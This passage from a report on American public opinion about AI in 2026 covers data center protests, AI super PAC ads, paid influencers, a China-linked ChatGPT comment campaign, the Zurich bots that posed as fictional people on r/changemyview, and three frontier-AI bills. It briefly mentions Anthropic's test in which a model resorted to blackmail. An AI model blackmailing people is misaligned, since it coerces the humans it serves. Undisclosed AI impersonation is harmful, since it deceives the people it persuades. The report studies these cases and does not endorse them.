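Hundreds of local groups had formed to oppose data centers before a national coalition launched in June, though some critics think outside organizations created the opposition. Trump called the protests part of a "sick conspiracy", and the advocacy group Power the Future blames professional environmental organizations. The movement does have national backing. More than 500 organizations have joined the coalition's call for a national halt, according to Food & Water Watch's *The New Coalition Taking on Big Tech’s AI Data Centers* (2026). But *Inside Ohio’s Revolt Against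 Data Centers* (Gearino, 2026) found that the leaders of Ohio's campaign included an outdoor-tourism guide and a lawyer from the rural south of the state.

The votes also don't show what Americans want done about AI models. The places that voted weren't a random sample, and a person who loves ChatGPT may not want a data center next door. Voters also had to weigh the local tax revenue that data centers bring, which Power the Future puts at $890 million a year in Loudoun County, Virginia. The case shows that residents who organize online can win binding decisions about buildings, whatever they believe about AI's capabilities.

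### Paid and hidden influence

Industry money went mainly into elections. The political group Leading the Future, which opposes rules that it says constrain AI innovation, has received $125 million from OpenAI's president, his wife, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and its founders. Its rival, Public First Action, favors safety rules and has received $40 million from Anthropic. In *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, Koltai (2026) examined more than 300 online video ad campaigns and found that the ads often didn't mention AI. Leading the Future funded one ad praising a Democrat who "fought back against MAGA" and another praising a Republican as a "MAGA warrior".

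This is a problem for oversight even if the ads change nobody's mind about AI, because voters may help decide AI policy without knowing that AI policy was why the ads ran. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, calculated that the two networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries, including $21.3 million for or against a single candidate, Alex Bores. But by late October, only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Campaign finance observers told Sledge that the groups had realized how unpopular AI was.

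Safety campaigners have put more effort into online creators. ControlAI, a British nonprofit, got just over 8,000 views in total on its own YouTube channel in 2025 and early 2026, but one paid collaboration got 1.6 million and a sponsored episode of the popular channel SciShow got 1.8 million. The Future of Life Institute has funded 30 projects to make content about AI safety and launched an $8 million advertising campaign, according to *'Protect what's human'* (Combs, 2026).

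David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, blames a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for the public's negative view of AI. But concern rose sharply in 2023 and the institute began funding creators in 2025, so the timing doesn't fit his explanation well. The campaigners do, however, have an incentive to exaggerate. The YouTuber Drew Spartz told The Philadelphia Inquirer that his video on Anthropic's blackmail experiment failed at first, then reached 10 million views after he changed "blackmail" in the title to "murder". The new title referred to a contrived test in which nobody could die.

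Creators have also had offers from the other side. IBTimes UK's *Influencers Reportedly Being Paid to Frame Chinese AI as a Threat* says marketing agencies offered some influencers thousands of dollars per video to promote American AI, and suggested scripts for mentioning it while they cooked or looked after children. Viewers can discount an advertisement more easily than a remark that seems to come up naturally.

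Some influence comes from people who hide who they are. OpenAI's *"Data Center Bandwagon" Campaign* (2026) describes accounts, probably run from China, whose operators posed as Americans and linked to genuine news stories. They used ChatGPT to write comments and draw comic strips blaming data centers for higher electricity costs. OpenAI has a reason to publicize such a campaign because it needs data centers, but it published examples of the posts. Axios' *China-linked operatives used ChatGPT to influence data centers debate* (2026) reported that the campaign didn't appear effective. The campaign is therefore a poor reason to dismiss the hundreds of thousands of people who joined local groups.

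Hidden AI comments can go unnoticed on a forum for months. From November 2024 to March 2025, University of Zurich researchers used bots to post more than a thousand comments under invented identities on r/changemyview, a subreddit where people invite others to argue against their opinions. The researchers used dozens of accounts and reviewed the comments before posting them (Willison, 2025, *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments*). One bot posed as a sexual assault survivor and another as a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*.

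The moderators learned of the experiment when the researchers emailed them. The researchers apologized for breaking the subreddit's rule against AI comments but called the study crucial, "even if it meant disobeying the rules", according to the email quoted in eWeek's *University Ran Secret AI Tests on Users*. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reported that the university stood by its approval of the study but said the lead researcher had received a warning. Reddit made legal demands, and the researchers decided not to publish their results.

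The episode suggests that even good moderators can't reliably tell who is posting, so an official who counts comments to judge support for an AI bill could be counting many that one person posted with a chatbot. It is poor evidence of how persuasive AI comments are, because the results are unpublished.

### What mistaken beliefs could do to the bills in Congress

By December 4, 2026, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals to regulate the most advanced AI, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). None is law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

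The proposals differ in how strictly they would regulate AI developers. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards, while Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside companies, make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow.

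Someone who gets AI's capabilities wrong could misjudge these measures in either direction.

| Measure | If people underrate AI | If people overrate AI |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before release | It looks like paperwork for a glitchy chatbot | It looks like keeping a flawless doctor from patients |
| Limits on the growth of capabilities | They look pointless, because progress has stalled | They look too late, because AI is already out of control |
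| Liability for unintended actions | It looks unnecessary, because software only does what users tell it | People may blame the AI and overlook the company |

Underrating AI could matter most for the timing of regulation. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start, and the rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores shows how much models can improve in eight. A regulator could begin work with tests designed for models that companies had long since replaced. To someone who thinks AI has reached a plateau, the delay sounds harmless.

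Overrating AI could lead legislators to prepare for the wrong danger. A person who believed the Moltbook screenshots might want emergency powers against a rebellion and give little thought to liability, although the false police tip is much closer to what a liability rule would cover. Someone else might oppose any delay because they assume a model that proves famous theorems can also run a hospital.

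The same mistake can also lead someone to oppose one kind of AI regulation and support another. Someone who thinks AI is unreliable may reject a limit on capabilities but want very strict liability. A poll that measures only support for "more regulation" would not show this difference.

All of this is hypothetical, and no evidence shows that a forum claim has changed the wording of any of the three proposals. Few voters rank AI among their top issues, so mistakes by legislators and their aides probably matter more than mistakes by the public. Researchers could interview aides and compare their answers with successive drafts to learn where the aides' ideas about AI came from.

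### Remedies

Public education is the most direct way to address mistaken beliefs. It would have to be kept current, because a 2025 lesson on AI's limits would now mislead people about its ability in mathematics. Education also doesn't change the distribution of power. A town's residents can understand language models well and still not know what information is being withheld from them under a nondisclosure agreement.

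For that reason, Chowdhary, Zhang and Green prefer contestation to literacy. They recommend undermining the legitimacy of people who spread hype and building collective power to pursue other paths for AI. Residents in the data center campaigns, for example, used collective power and won without first having to settle what AI can do. Attacking legitimacy is riskier, because people who learn to distrust everyone at an AI company may also reject accurate test results and employees' warnings.

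Officials can use representative polls to learn what a cross-section of the public thinks, including people who never post. But a respondent may be hearing about a bill for the first time, and Moreira and colleagues point out that surveys limit what participants can say.

Citizens' assemblies try to fix this by having randomly chosen people hear evidence, discuss it and make recommendations. Governments can hold similar discussions online. Moreira and colleagues describe a national deliberation in Taiwan about deepfakes and forged media that used a Stanford University platform. They also describe Polis, which lets people vote on each other's statements and identifies groups with similar opinions. Researchers have used Polis to collect preferences for how chatbots should behave.

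Assemblies depend heavily on what the organizers show members. If the briefing on AI's capabilities is a year old, members may reach a careful conclusion about a technology that has since changed. Officials can also ignore the recommendations, which they can't do with a binding ballot measure.

Platforms could make online opinion easier to interpret. *How Far Did They Go?* (2026), an analysis of the Zurich comments, suggests that research guidelines should cover consulting communities, disclosing AI authorship and banning impersonation. A bot can still be useful when its authorship is disclosed. In *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions*, Vuk, Sarasua and Gilardi (2025) found that their bot broadened the range of arguments even when people knew it was AI. But r/changemyview already prohibited undisclosed AI comments, and the Zurich researchers posted them anyway,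 so platforms would need some way to detect violations. Platforms could also give outside researchers enough data to test Cuban's claim that their algorithms favor posts against AI.

An official who wants to know what the public thinks of the MONITOR Act should start with a random-sample poll and, if there is time, an assembly. Forums are more useful for finding out what to ask. If people on r/ChatbotAddiction describe a problem that no agency is tracking, a congressional committee can ask the companies for their records, and pollsters can measure how common it is.
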